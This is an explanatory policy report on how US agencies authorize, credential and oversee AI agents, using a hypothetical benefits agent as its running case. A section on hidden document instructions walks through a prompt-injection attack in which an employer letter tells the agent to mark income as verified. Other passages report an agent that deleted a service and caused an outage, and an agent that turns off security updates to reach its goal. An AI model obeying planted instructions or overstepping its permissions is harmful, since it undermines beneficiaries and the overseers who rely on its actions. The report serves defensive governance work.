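In March 2026 the Defense Department, also called the Department of War, released Agent Designer on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Staff describe the assistant they want in ordinary language, and the tool builds it. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said the tool was available to all 3 million personnel and that teams could share the results "for immediate deployment". Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to an unnamed Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

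The same official said the agents have a formal ATO at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information on national security systems. Breaking Defense did not report that anyone reviewed each agent separately, and this is unlikely because, at five minutes per agent, one person would need more than four years of full-time work. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly 2026), describes Agent Designer as a feature within a product the department was already using. The ATO therefore most likely covers the platform, and each new agent operates under it. That would fit the official's remark that the authorization relies on "clear operational boundaries".

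A platform-wide ATO is sensible if the platform tightly limits what any agent can do. Popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which people are supposed to review before submitting. Many are probably closer to chatbots with saved instructions than to the benefits agent. The agents had been used in about 1.1 million sessions in total, an average of only about 11 each. But if the department later lets them send messages or change records in other systems, the ATO would cover thousands of combinations of instructions and powers that no official has seen.

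This policy also differs awkwardly from the advice of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. On May 1, the NSA and its partners recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but Impact Level 5 is for sensitive information. By September, staff could also use special versions of ChatGPT and Grok at that level, according to Fortune (2026), though that doesn't establish that either was acting as an agent.

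### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

NIST plans to help with the "select controls" step by writing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to DHInsights, the single-agent overlay would cover tools such as coding assistants that can act on their own within an organization. The multi-agent overlay would cover agents that coordinate on a complex task.

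Neither agent overlay was available in draft when NIST last updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), on October 20. The update changed the project's name to match the "Super Intelligence" order. The page still listed both overlays as proposed use cases, and the only outline available, from January 2026, was for predictive AI. Staff preparing the benefits agent's ATO must still work out how the general controls apply to the agent.

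The finished overlays should make it harder to overlook an obvious safeguard. They may do less to improve the agent's judgment, since NIST says they focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A list of controls also would not settle who is responsible when the benefits agent requests a wage figure from another agency's agent and receives a wrong one.

### Why nobody knows how long an ATO takes

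Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages. The study therefore relies on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, press reports and the experiences of authorizing officials, program managers and contractors. It follows an imaginary military program that wants to field a commercial swarm of AI-enabled drones. This method is good at finding obstacles but can't show how common they are. Civilian agencies may not face all of the same obstacles.

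People also measure authorization time from different starting points. A program manager counts from the contract award, while an authorizing official counts from the arrival of a complete package, so their honest answers can differ by a year. The study's closest thing to a measurement is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to portals. Twenty projects from one firm can't represent the whole government, but they suggest that some of the delay has little to do with security.

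Carroll's main finding is that the first half of the process takes a disproportionate share of the time for a first ATO. Programs spend months looking for an official with the right authority and enough time, and then finding out what that official requires. There is no accessible directory of authorizing officials, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with different procedures. Some programs look for the official who seems likely to ask for the least, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping". This could defeat the purpose of having an official decide whether to authorize a risky agent.

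Reusing an earlier approval, which officials call reciprocity, ought to save much of this work. Carroll gives three reasons why it often fails:

- Officials require different controls and documents, even for similar missions and technology.
- Programs can't search one another's records. When they do find a useful assessment, they need permission to read it and must then work out which parts apply to their own use.
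- Officials have no strong incentive to rely on someone else's assessment.

Some caution about reusing evidence is justified for agents. A disability office that wanted the benefits agent could reuse the evidence about encryption and login, but it should not reuse the evidence about how well the agent matches income records, because the office's cases would be different.

### Continuous authorization

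The Defense Department has been trying to move away from approvals based on a system's condition on one day. Katie Arrington, then its acting chief information officer, called the ATO "a snapshot in time" and asked why the department wouldn't move to a continuous one. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began using a continuous ATO in 2018. An official authorized the unit's process for building and checking software, so developers could release updates without a new ATO each time.

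The department's formal criteria, set in 2024, require continuous monitoring of a system's controls, active defense against attacks, and development practices that build security checks into each release. In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a broader replacement for its static checklists. The construct's ten principles include automation, critical controls and reciprocity. Carroll considers it too recent to evaluate. NIST's framework also lets an official drop the end date of an ATO if monitoring is good enough to support regular decisions about the risk.

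Monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll finds that programs rarely achieve it and that officials instead grant authorizations to operate that last one to three years. Continuous authorization also does little to help a program seeking its first approval.

For an agent, continuous authorization could be a large improvement or a way of approving changes that nobody has examined. Ordinary security scans will find a missing patch, but they won't detect that the benefits agent has started treating one-off bonuses as regular income since its model changed. To catch that, the agency would have to rerun cases with known answers after every update and have caseworkers check a sample of real decisions. The department's 2024 criteria, as Carroll describes them, don't mention such tests.

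### Carroll's five recommendations

Carroll's proposals are mainly for the military and the intelligence agencies. The difficulty ratings below are Carroll's own.

| Proposal | Difficulty | Risk or limit that Carroll identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the most important controls and each official's area of authority | Easy | Must leave out names, vulnerabilities and details of implementation |
| Put ATO documents in one machine-readable format, with AI tools to help | Medium | AI translation between many different formats would be less accurate |
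| Pay for AI "red teams" that attack each system continuously to find weaknesses | Hard | Staff may trust the AI too much, and it may be wrong or turn against the system |
| Try AI agents that collect security assessments for reuse | Hard | A store of many systems' weaknesses would attract attackers |
| Make reuse automatic for defined classes of system, and reward good security | Easy | Depends on the red teams and needs a list of excluded systems |

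The first proposal looks like the best value because it is cheap and shortens the time programs spend searching for an official, when nobody is reviewing anything. The third and fourth would use agents to deal with a shortage of human experts, but those agents would need their own ATOs and would raise the same problems as the benefits agent. Carroll wants people to govern and audit them, and would test the reuse agents on low-impact, unclassified systems first and permanently bar them from nuclear command systems.

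Automatic reuse is the proposal that fits agents worst. It would let every military service use a system once one office had granted it an ATO, but an agent that is safe with one office's tools can be dangerous with another's. Carroll does reject a more radical proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, to drop the compliance checks that come before approval and make vendors pay if something goes wrong. Carroll points out that a fine can't undo the exposure of sensitive data or a loss of life.

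### When delay protects people and when it doesn't

The case against delay is strongest when a fix is ready but not yet authorized. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". This is one person's account, and Carroll says only that the deaths may have been preventable. An Amazon Web Services employee complained that slow approvals keep the company from offering its more secure designs in the separate clouds it runs for government.

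In the 2026 defense authorization act, Congress responded to such complaints by requiring the military to set deadlines for ATOs, allow appeals and justify delays in writing. Until then, officials could be blamed for a breach if they approved a system too quickly but faced no comparable penalty for approving it too slowly.

There is also a good case for making people wait for authorization. Breaking Defense recounts a report that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting over. It didn't need a person's permission to do this, and it caused a 13-hour outage. A competent reviewer might well have asked beforehand whether the agent could delete things on its own. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, argues that the military is in a race and can't be so deliberate, but an agency that pays benefits is not in that kind of race.

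Both arguments are right about different parts of the wait, because testing an agent can protect people and waiting for a portal password doesn't. Without data on each stage, Congress can't tell how much testing and how much idle waiting its deadlines will remove. A deadline may well cut testing first, because an official can shorten a review more easily than find more staff.

An update to an AI agent can also fix one problem and introduce a new risk. A new model may be better at ignoring malicious instructions in documents but worse at judging unusual incomes. The benefits agency could install it immediately but stop the agent from changing payments until staff have rerun their tests. This would address the known flaw without waiting for the paperwork, though caseworkers would have more to do for a few days.

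## Agents' accounts, credentials and permissions

The agency can stop the benefits agent from changing payments by removing one permission from the agent's account in the payment system, without the vendor's help. Access rights are also the limit an agent meets most often. An authorization to operate (ATO) can last three years, but the systems an agent uses check its account every time it calls them. An agent that makes six calls on each of 100,000 cases a year is checked 600,000 times.

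An agent also needs a tool for each action. If its account may send email but it has no mail tool, it can't send any. The tool list is a weak limit if it includes a general tool such as a web browser or command line, because the agent can then do almost anything the account permits.

In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, two of the institute's identity specialists warn that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten password that gives it more access.

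Four terms describe how a computer system decides whether to let an agent act. Identification is a claim about which person or program is making a request, usually made with a name or number. Authentication checks that claim, for example with a password or cryptographic key. Authorization determines what the identity may do, such as read a wage record or lower a payment. An ATO is a different kind of authorization. Delegation means letting another person or program use part of one's authority, as when a caseworker hands a case to the agent. A non-person identity is an account or credential that belongs to software rather than a human.

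### Login rules for people with smart cards

Federal employees and contractors log in mainly with a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, a smart card that agencies issue after vetting the holder. OMB's identity policy, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019), makes the card their primary means of access to federal systems. It describes the credential as tied to "a human credential holder", so an agent can't have one. An agent with its own account therefore can't get into a payment system that accepts only PIV logins, but an agent on the laptop of a caseworker who has already logged in probably can. The rule is meant to establish who is using a system, but it can push staff toward running agents under human names.

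The same policy does cover software. Agencies must manage the identities of non-person entities, including AI, so that each is "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and they must have a way to issue, update, revoke and destroy the credentials. OMB wrote the policy more than three years before ChatGPT came out, but it fits agents well. However, it doesn't specify how narrow a permission should be or how soon a credential should expire. It also exempts national security systems, so it probably doesn't apply to the 103,000 agents that Pentagon staff built.

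Agencies have had trouble following it. According to GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021, last updated April 2025), agencies mostly try to reuse their procedures for human staff. Some request forms have a field for the location of the worker's desk but none for the person who looks after the software. Teams that can't get an individual account for an agent sometimes run it on a shared one.

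### One wrong payment under three designs

Suppose again that a clerical error has put another person's wages in a recipient's record, and the agent has lowered the recipient's payment as a result. How easily the agency can trace the mistake depends on how it gave the agent access.

The quickest way to give the agent access is to let it use a caseworker's own account. The agent can then open every file the caseworker can, including unrelated cases and the caseworker's email. If it lowers a payment, the change appears in the log under the caseworker's name, and the caseworker has to explain a decision they may never have seen. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. One advantage is that the caseworker's own limits, such as a cap on payment changes, still apply to the agent. But an agent rarely needs all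 of one person's access, and the trade publication MeriTalk advises agencies not to grant it just because the agent is working on that person's behalf.

The agency could instead use a shared service account, which lets programs run without anyone logged in. The agent might share one with a script that reconciles all payments overnight. The script needs access to every case, so the agent gets it too. The log shows only the account's name, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent or the script lowered the payment. If the agency shuts the account down, the script stops as well. GSA's *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?* lists system and group accounts with excessive privileges as a typical shortcut. Many programs also log in with a fixed key that works for anyone who obtains it, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs.

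In the third design, the agent has its own identity and receives short-lived permissions for one task at a time:

1. The agency registers the agent and names an employee who answers for it.
2. A caseworker assigns a case. The agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key and requests access to that case.
3. An authorization service checks the request against the agency's policy. It issues a token, a kind of digital pass, that lets the agent read this file, look up this person's wages and change this payment for the next 15 minutes.
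4. The payment system checks the token, makes the change and logs the agent, the caseworker and the case.
5. The token expires.

The agent still lowers the wrong payment, because it had permission to change that payment. But the agency can find out which agent did it and on whose authority, and suspend that agent without locking anyone else out.

| Design | What the agent can reach | What the log shows | Who answers for the error |
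|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's account | everything the caseworker can | the caseworker | the caseworker, perhaps unfairly |
| Shared service account | every case | the account's name | unclear, probably the team that runs the account |
| Own identity, one task at a time | one case, for minutes | agent, caseworker and case | the named employee, and the caseworker for any checks assigned to them |

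The third design is the best for an agent that can change payments, though it can't settle who is legally responsible for errors. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a paper by a working group of officials and vendors, points out that current law assumes human decision-makers and doesn't clearly assign blame when an agent makes a mistake. Before assigning the first case, the agency should decide who has to check what.

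The working group also doubts that today's login technology can support such a design. OAuth, the protocol behind most "sign in with Google" buttons, tends to grant permissions as broad as "read data", but an agent may need only one department's budget reports from the last 90 days. The group wants agencies to adopt decentralized digital identities. It also warns that 1,000 agents could generate 7.4 million authentications a day. NIST, however, points to an OAuth extension that allows much more detailed permissions, and holds that organizations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

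NIST's position seems more plausible for the benefits agent. ATARC's figure works out to 7,400 authentications a day per agent, while the benefits agent would need about 1,600 even if it reauthenticated for every call. Several members of the group also work for companies that sell identity products, although they wrote in a personal capacity.

Old software may be a bigger obstacle. If the payment system recognizes only fixed roles such as "caseworker", the agency has to put another program in front of it to check the tokens, and that program needs broad access of its own.

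The agency also has to predict what access the agent will need. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public, in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the agency grants too little access, the agent will keep asking a caseworker for more. NIST's specialists expect people who get many such requests to start clicking "allow" without reading them. One remedy is to have the caseworker approve a whole plan at the start, but this works only if the agent keeps to the plan.

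### Scoring the benefits agent

Agencies can use GSA's playbook to decide how much supervision an agent's identity needs. The playbook calls such software a "digital worker" and adds up points for six factors. The benefits agent might score as follows.

| Factor | Benefits agent | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | works unattended | 10 |
| Data | personal information | 55 |
| Network | internal and external | 10 |
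| Effect of output | mission-critical operations | 90 |
| Account | standard, not administrator | 10 |
| Acting on its conclusions | without prior human review | 10 |
| Total | | 185 |

A total above 90 is "critical", the highest level. The agent would total 100 even with the lowest score for the effect of its output. At this level the playbook suggests that the agency's chief information officer, its chief information security officer or someone of equal rank act as sponsor. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, is responsible for the agent's compliance and reconfirms that responsibility every six months. A custodian, who may be a contractor, runs the agent day to day. The custodian should have about as much access as the agent, which makes it harder for someone with little access to gain more by controlling an agent.

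The score is less useful for choosing permissions. If the agency removed the agent's power to change payments, so that it only made recommendations, that step alone would lower the total from 185 to 175, because a standard account scores 10 whether it can write or only read. Requiring a caseworker to approve each change would lower the total by just 5. Either step would prevent many wrong payments, but an agency that looked only at the score would see little reason to take it.

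### Instructions hidden in a document

A token identifies the agent calling the payment system, but not who influenced the agent's decision. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its task and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text.

Suppose a recipient declares too little income and submits an employer's letter with hidden text instructing the agent to treat that income as verified. If the agent follows the instruction, the payment stays too high. No system blocks the agent, because it uses a valid account, opens a file it needs for the case and records a result it has permission to record. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little authority tricks a trusted program into misusing its greater authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988.

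Least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the access its task requires, limits the damage an agent can do. If the agent uses the shared service account, the letter could lead it to change other people's payments. If it can also email any address, it might send their wage records to a stranger. If the agent instead has a token for one case and a mail tool that writes only to the address on file, it can mishandle only that case.

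The model would still have followed the instructions in the letter. The person with the strongest motive to plant them is probably the recipient, whose payment the agent has permission to change. Filters that look for suspicious text help, but the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes controls on inputs as only a partial remedy. A stronger protection would be ordinary software that marks an income as verified only if the wage database returned a matching figure, whatever the letter says.

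### The multinational guidance of May 2026

The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege: the agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its credentials. A calendar assistant might be able to read everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's.
- Design and configuration: a system checks permissions once, at start-up, and goes on relying on the answer. In the guidance's example, an attacker who compromises a scheduling component uses this to get from customer support into billing and refunds.
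- Behavior: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, for instance by turning off security updates because they require a restart and its goal is to keep a server running.
- Structure: errors spread through connected agents and tools, as when one agent accepts another's invented output as fact.
- Accountability: several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't reveal which one caused it.

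Narrow permissions deal fairly well with the privilege and configuration risks, and separate identities help with accountability. Both do much less about an agent that behaves badly within its permissions. To limit that risk, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a human approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. They also advise agencies to prevent agents from changing their own privileges and to keep agents in environments where they can't write to the logs.

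They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so the benefits agent, which handles income data and can cut someone's support, is a poor place to start. They also advise widening access in stages as experience accumulates. The agency could sensibly start with an agent that answers staff questions about published benefit rules, but its success would reveal little about how an agent handles two conflicting wage records.

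### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a program to help agents work securely across different companies' systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry standards and shared protocols, and includes research on topics including how agents prove their identity. NIST says the guidelines it plans to produce will be voluntary.

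The concept paper by Booth and colleagues is part of a separate project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They want to show how existing standards can link an agent's actions to its identity and to the person who delegated the task. The center plans to build a working example from commercial products and write a practice guide based on it. The project starts with agents inside an organization and leaves out unknown agents from outside, so at least at first it won't help the benefits agency tell whether a message on its public website comes from a recipient or from the recipient's AI agent.

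*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By November the center had published a summary and opened an online resource hub. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, and the draft project description had yet to come out. For now, an agency that gives an agent access has to design the arrangement itself.

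### Which of these rules bind agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue directives that federal civilian agencies must follow. In June 2026, it used this power to make agencies fix security flaws by deadlines based on risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The directive may force the benefits agency to patch the software around its agent sooner, but it does not address what the agent may do.

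CISA's later documents on AI are advisory. In October, it and the NSA published voluntary guidance for developers on isolating advanced models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In December, it issued guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). As of early December 2026, neither CISA nor the White House appears to have issued a binding order specifically about agents' accounts or permissions. The September order on "Super Intelligence" changed only the term agencies use for AI.

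| Source | Force | Consequence for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| OMB identity policy, 2019 | binding, except for national security systems | needs a distinguishable identity and revocable credentials |
| CISA directive, June 2026 | binding on civilian agencies | agency must fix software flaws by risk |
| GSA playbook | advice | should have a sponsor and a custodian |
| Multinational guidance, May 2026 | advice | is too risky a place to start |
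| NIST's agent projects | voluntary and unfinished | none yet |

GSA's playbook is not official policy or mandated action, according to its disclaimer, even though it often uses "SHALL" and "MANDATORY" in capitals.

Advice can become binding in two ways. An authorizing official can make any of it a condition of an agent's ATO. NIST can also add requirements for AI agents to its Digital Identity Guidelines. The OMB policy that Vought signed requires agencies to implement those guidelines, including later versions, so agencies would have to follow them without a new order from the White House.

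Until then, an agency could give the benefits agent its own name, a password that lasts for years and access to every case, and still comply with the identity policy. Only the agent's ATO could prevent this, if the official who signs it asks how much access the agent needs. The policy does make a shared service account hard to justify, because nobody can distinguish the agent from the other programs that use it.

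## High-impact uses, levels of autonomy and human oversight

Even if the agency gave the benefits agent its own identity and narrow permissions, it could still be wrong to let the agent cut payments. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 sets requirements based on what an agency uses AI for. If the output matters enough to people, the agency has to test the AI, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. These duties probably wouldn't apply to an agent that only sorted employees' travel claims, even if it ran on the same model.

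### What counts as high-impact

The definition comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), to give M-25-21 its full title. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
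- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programs
- their access to critical government services or resources
- people's health and safety
- public safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The wording "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having someone sign off on the decision.

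The memorandum does not cover robotic process automation or other software that follows only rules written by people. A script that compared two incomes and cut the payment automatically would be exempt. This exemption is a large gap because simple software can do a lot of damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme used crude income averaging, not machine learning, to demand repayment of welfare debts that hundreds of thousands of people did not owe.

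OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They fall roughly into these areas:

- physical safety: critical infrastructure and traffic control, robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people, attack or active defense, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed
- health care, including diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance
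- policing, security and borders: access to government buildings, sanctions and export controls, law-enforcement uses such as crime forecasts, risk assessments of foreign nationals, and biometric identification in public places
- limits on protected speech
- benefits and other critical services, federal employment, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision

The benefits agent lowers payments, which plainly has a material effect on someone's access to government resources. The benefits category includes decisions on whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit. An agency might argue that this category doesn't fit because the agent doesn't end eligibility, but the list of categories isn't exhaustive.

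To rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact, an official writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the chief AI officer. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, and OMB can ask for the full document. The chief AI officer may overrule the official at any time but doesn't have to approve the decision first. The presumption is weaker than it sounds because OMB's list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can rebut it by denying that its AI serves as one.

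### The seven minimum practices

An agency must apply seven practices to each high-impact use, or safely stop using the AI.

| Practice | What it could mean for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run it on realistic cases. If the vendor keeps the model closed, send it questions and study the answers. |
| Impact assessment | Set out its purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop it reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. |
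| Ongoing monitoring | Look for new kinds of error and for changes in the model or the wage data. |
| Staff training | Teach caseworkers how this particular agent tends to go wrong. |
| Human oversight | Choose oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe, such as a halt if reductions suddenly double. |
| Remedies | Give recipients a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. |
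| Feedback | Let recipients and caseworkers report problems. |

These practices cover much of what the security reviews leave out, such as whether the agent confuses people with similar names. The signature is separate from the authorization to operate (ATO). OMB encourages agencies to get the signature from an official accountable for the program's results, who probably understands benefits better than the official who signs the ATO.

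OMB does not require a person to approve each decision. Under this memorandum alone, the benefits agent could cut payments on its own if the agency monitored it and people could appeal. Other laws may be stricter about notice and hearings before a cut.

The agency also has to reassess the AI after a significant modification, meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. A new model behind the agent could easily qualify. But FedRAMP lets the vendor report a new model after switching to it, so the agency may be required to reassess the AI before it knows that anything has changed. The agency could detect such changes at low cost by rerunning a fixed set of test cases every morning.

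### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Wrongly cutting someone's benefits does as much harm in a pilot as outside one, but OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a six-month pilot with 5,000 benefit recipients might qualify.

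For a full deployment, the chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular application after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary.

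A waiver therefore takes more work than a finding that the AI isn't high-impact, and the agency must still follow the practices that weren't waived. An agency that wants fewer duties has good reason to consider whether it can make that finding before it turns to a waiver.

### How the personnel office reads "principal basis"

OMB doesn't define "principal basis". The fullest official interpretation of the term is in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo dated August 27, 2026, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but it covers only hiring, and its views are not official OMB determinations.

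OPM calls the test "functional, not formal", so an agency should find out what actually justifies a decision. The AI is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work. It is a principal basis if officials merely ratify what the AI produced, even though a human signed the decision.

On this reading, OPM considers four uses generally not high-impact:

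- drafting job announcements, interview questions and similar material
- screening and summarizing applications for an official who checks the underlying record
- looking for gaps in a file before a job offer
- analyzing completed hiring in the aggregate

Even scoring or ranking candidates can fall outside the definition if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

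OPM wanted to reassure agencies that had assumed any AI in hiring was high-impact. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, called these agencies "overly cautious." FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact. For example, an AI may summarize and recommend candidates without being subject to any of the minimum practices.

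OPM's conditions are strict but hard to enforce. The official is supposed to be sure of reaching the same result from the source documents alone. The only reliable way to know that is to read them, which uses up much of the time the AI saved. AI can still help by finding the right page in a long file. But OPM also wants agencies to hire within 80 days on average, and a manager in a hurry may do a quick review and record it as a careful one.

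### An agent that only ranks files

Suppose the benefits agent can't change payments but ranks 100,000 recipients by how likely their declared income is to be wrong. Caseworkers investigate the top 5,000 from scratch, and none cites the ranking as a reason for cutting payments. By OPM's reasoning, the agency could say that the caseworker's investigation justifies each decision.

That works for the 5,000 people at the top but not for the other 95,000, because nobody opens their files. Some of them may be receiving too little, and the ranking is the agency's only basis for deciding to do nothing. OMB recognizes this kind of risk in M-25-21, which mentions AI that "silently declines to take an action", but it ties the minimum practices to the narrower definition.

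Law firm Ropes & Gray raises a similar question about European rules. In its example, an AI scores 500 job applicants overnight, and a manager glances at its shortlist of 10 and invites them all. Even if the manager chose those 10, the AI alone seems to have rejected the other 490.

A ranking should probably count as high-impact whenever it determines whose case gets human attention. OPM's tracing condition supports the same conclusion for agents built on language models, because a model can give a plausible explanation of a score that doesn't reflect how it produced the score.

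### Fifty small steps

Now suppose the agent prepares a complete file and a caseworker decides the case. Preparing the file takes 50 steps, none of which settles the case by itself. The agent chooses which wage records to open, judges that two of them belong to the same person, treats a bonus as regular income, and leaves out a letter that seems irrelevant.

An agency that looks at each step separately will never find a principal basis for the decision, but one that treats the finished file as the output almost certainly will. The second reading is more sensible, since OMB's rules apply to a "use case" and the use here is preparing the decision. Errors also accumulate across steps. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 50 right in only about 61% of cases, though many of the errors would be harmless.

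Independent review is also harder here than with a single score, because the caseworker may read the whole file carefully and never learn about the missing letter. OPM anticipates part of this problem in hiring. It wants someone to validate AI-drafted job criteria before use, because they will shape every later judgment about applicants. Caseworkers could similarly check the benefits agent by rebuilding some files from the original records and comparing the results.

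### A reviewer who approves nearly everything

A caseworker who approves 99% of the agent's proposals may be approving them without checking them, or the agent may be very good. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 reductions a year and 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects those 100 and approves the rest, while a careless one who rejects 100 at random catches, on average, one mistake. Both approve 99% of the proposals, but only the careful reviewer's judgment justifies the reductions. The agency could find out which kind of reviewer it has by planting proposals it knows to be wrong and checking whether reviewers open the wage records before approving.

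An agency usually rebuts the presumption before it deploys the agent, when it has no such data, so the written determination is partly a forecast of how busy employees will behave. OPM's model language commits the agency to revisit the determination if audits show that the review isn't working as described, but this commitment has an effect only if someone does the audits.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

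Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and their answers varied a lot (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
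| Labor | Reported no non-compliant uses; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
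| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

An agency with a missing inventory may still have followed the practices, and Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had a year's notice, and the Biden administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024.

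The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may well be right for Copilot for Microsoft 365, which is an office assistant. Copilot Studio is harder to classify because it is a tool for building agents. Those agents could range from a lunch-menu bot to a system that screens job applicants, so each one needs its own classification.

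Few agencies were using waivers. FedScoop described one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for the independent review of a document search tool. The Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Homeland Security published its update later, and FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The agency gave no justification, which is a worse sign than a late inventory because agencies are supposed to give written reasons when they rebut the high-impact presumption.

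### Why 445 is a poor measure of risk

The combined 2025 inventory contains 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive. High-impact uses make up about one in eight of all listed uses and 59% of those at Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that only two of nearly 450 entries at Health and Human Services were high-impact and that the department had demoted several systems.

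The two departments probably apply the definition differently, because differences in their work alone don't convincingly explain the gap between 59% and less than 1%. A high share is to be expected at Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals where AI helps doctors examine colonoscopies and breast scans. The total also includes systems that are planned, in testing or retired. Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses in April, so it was probably running fewer than half of its 215.

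A department that labels its AI systems high-impact when in doubt looks riskier in the statistics than one that argues its systems don't qualify, even though the cautious department is probably safer for benefits recipients.

### The dispute over human review

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because, after staffing and contract cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, also reported his conditions for letting agents run alone. The agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. The agency should have analyzed its networks and should have a strong risk management framework and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal network and the internet. It should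 also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

These are good conditions for keeping out intruders, but they would do little for someone whose payment the agent cut after misreading a valid wage record, since the agent broke no network rule. Rojas works on security, so he may have been thinking of tasks such as sorting alerts rather than decisions about people.

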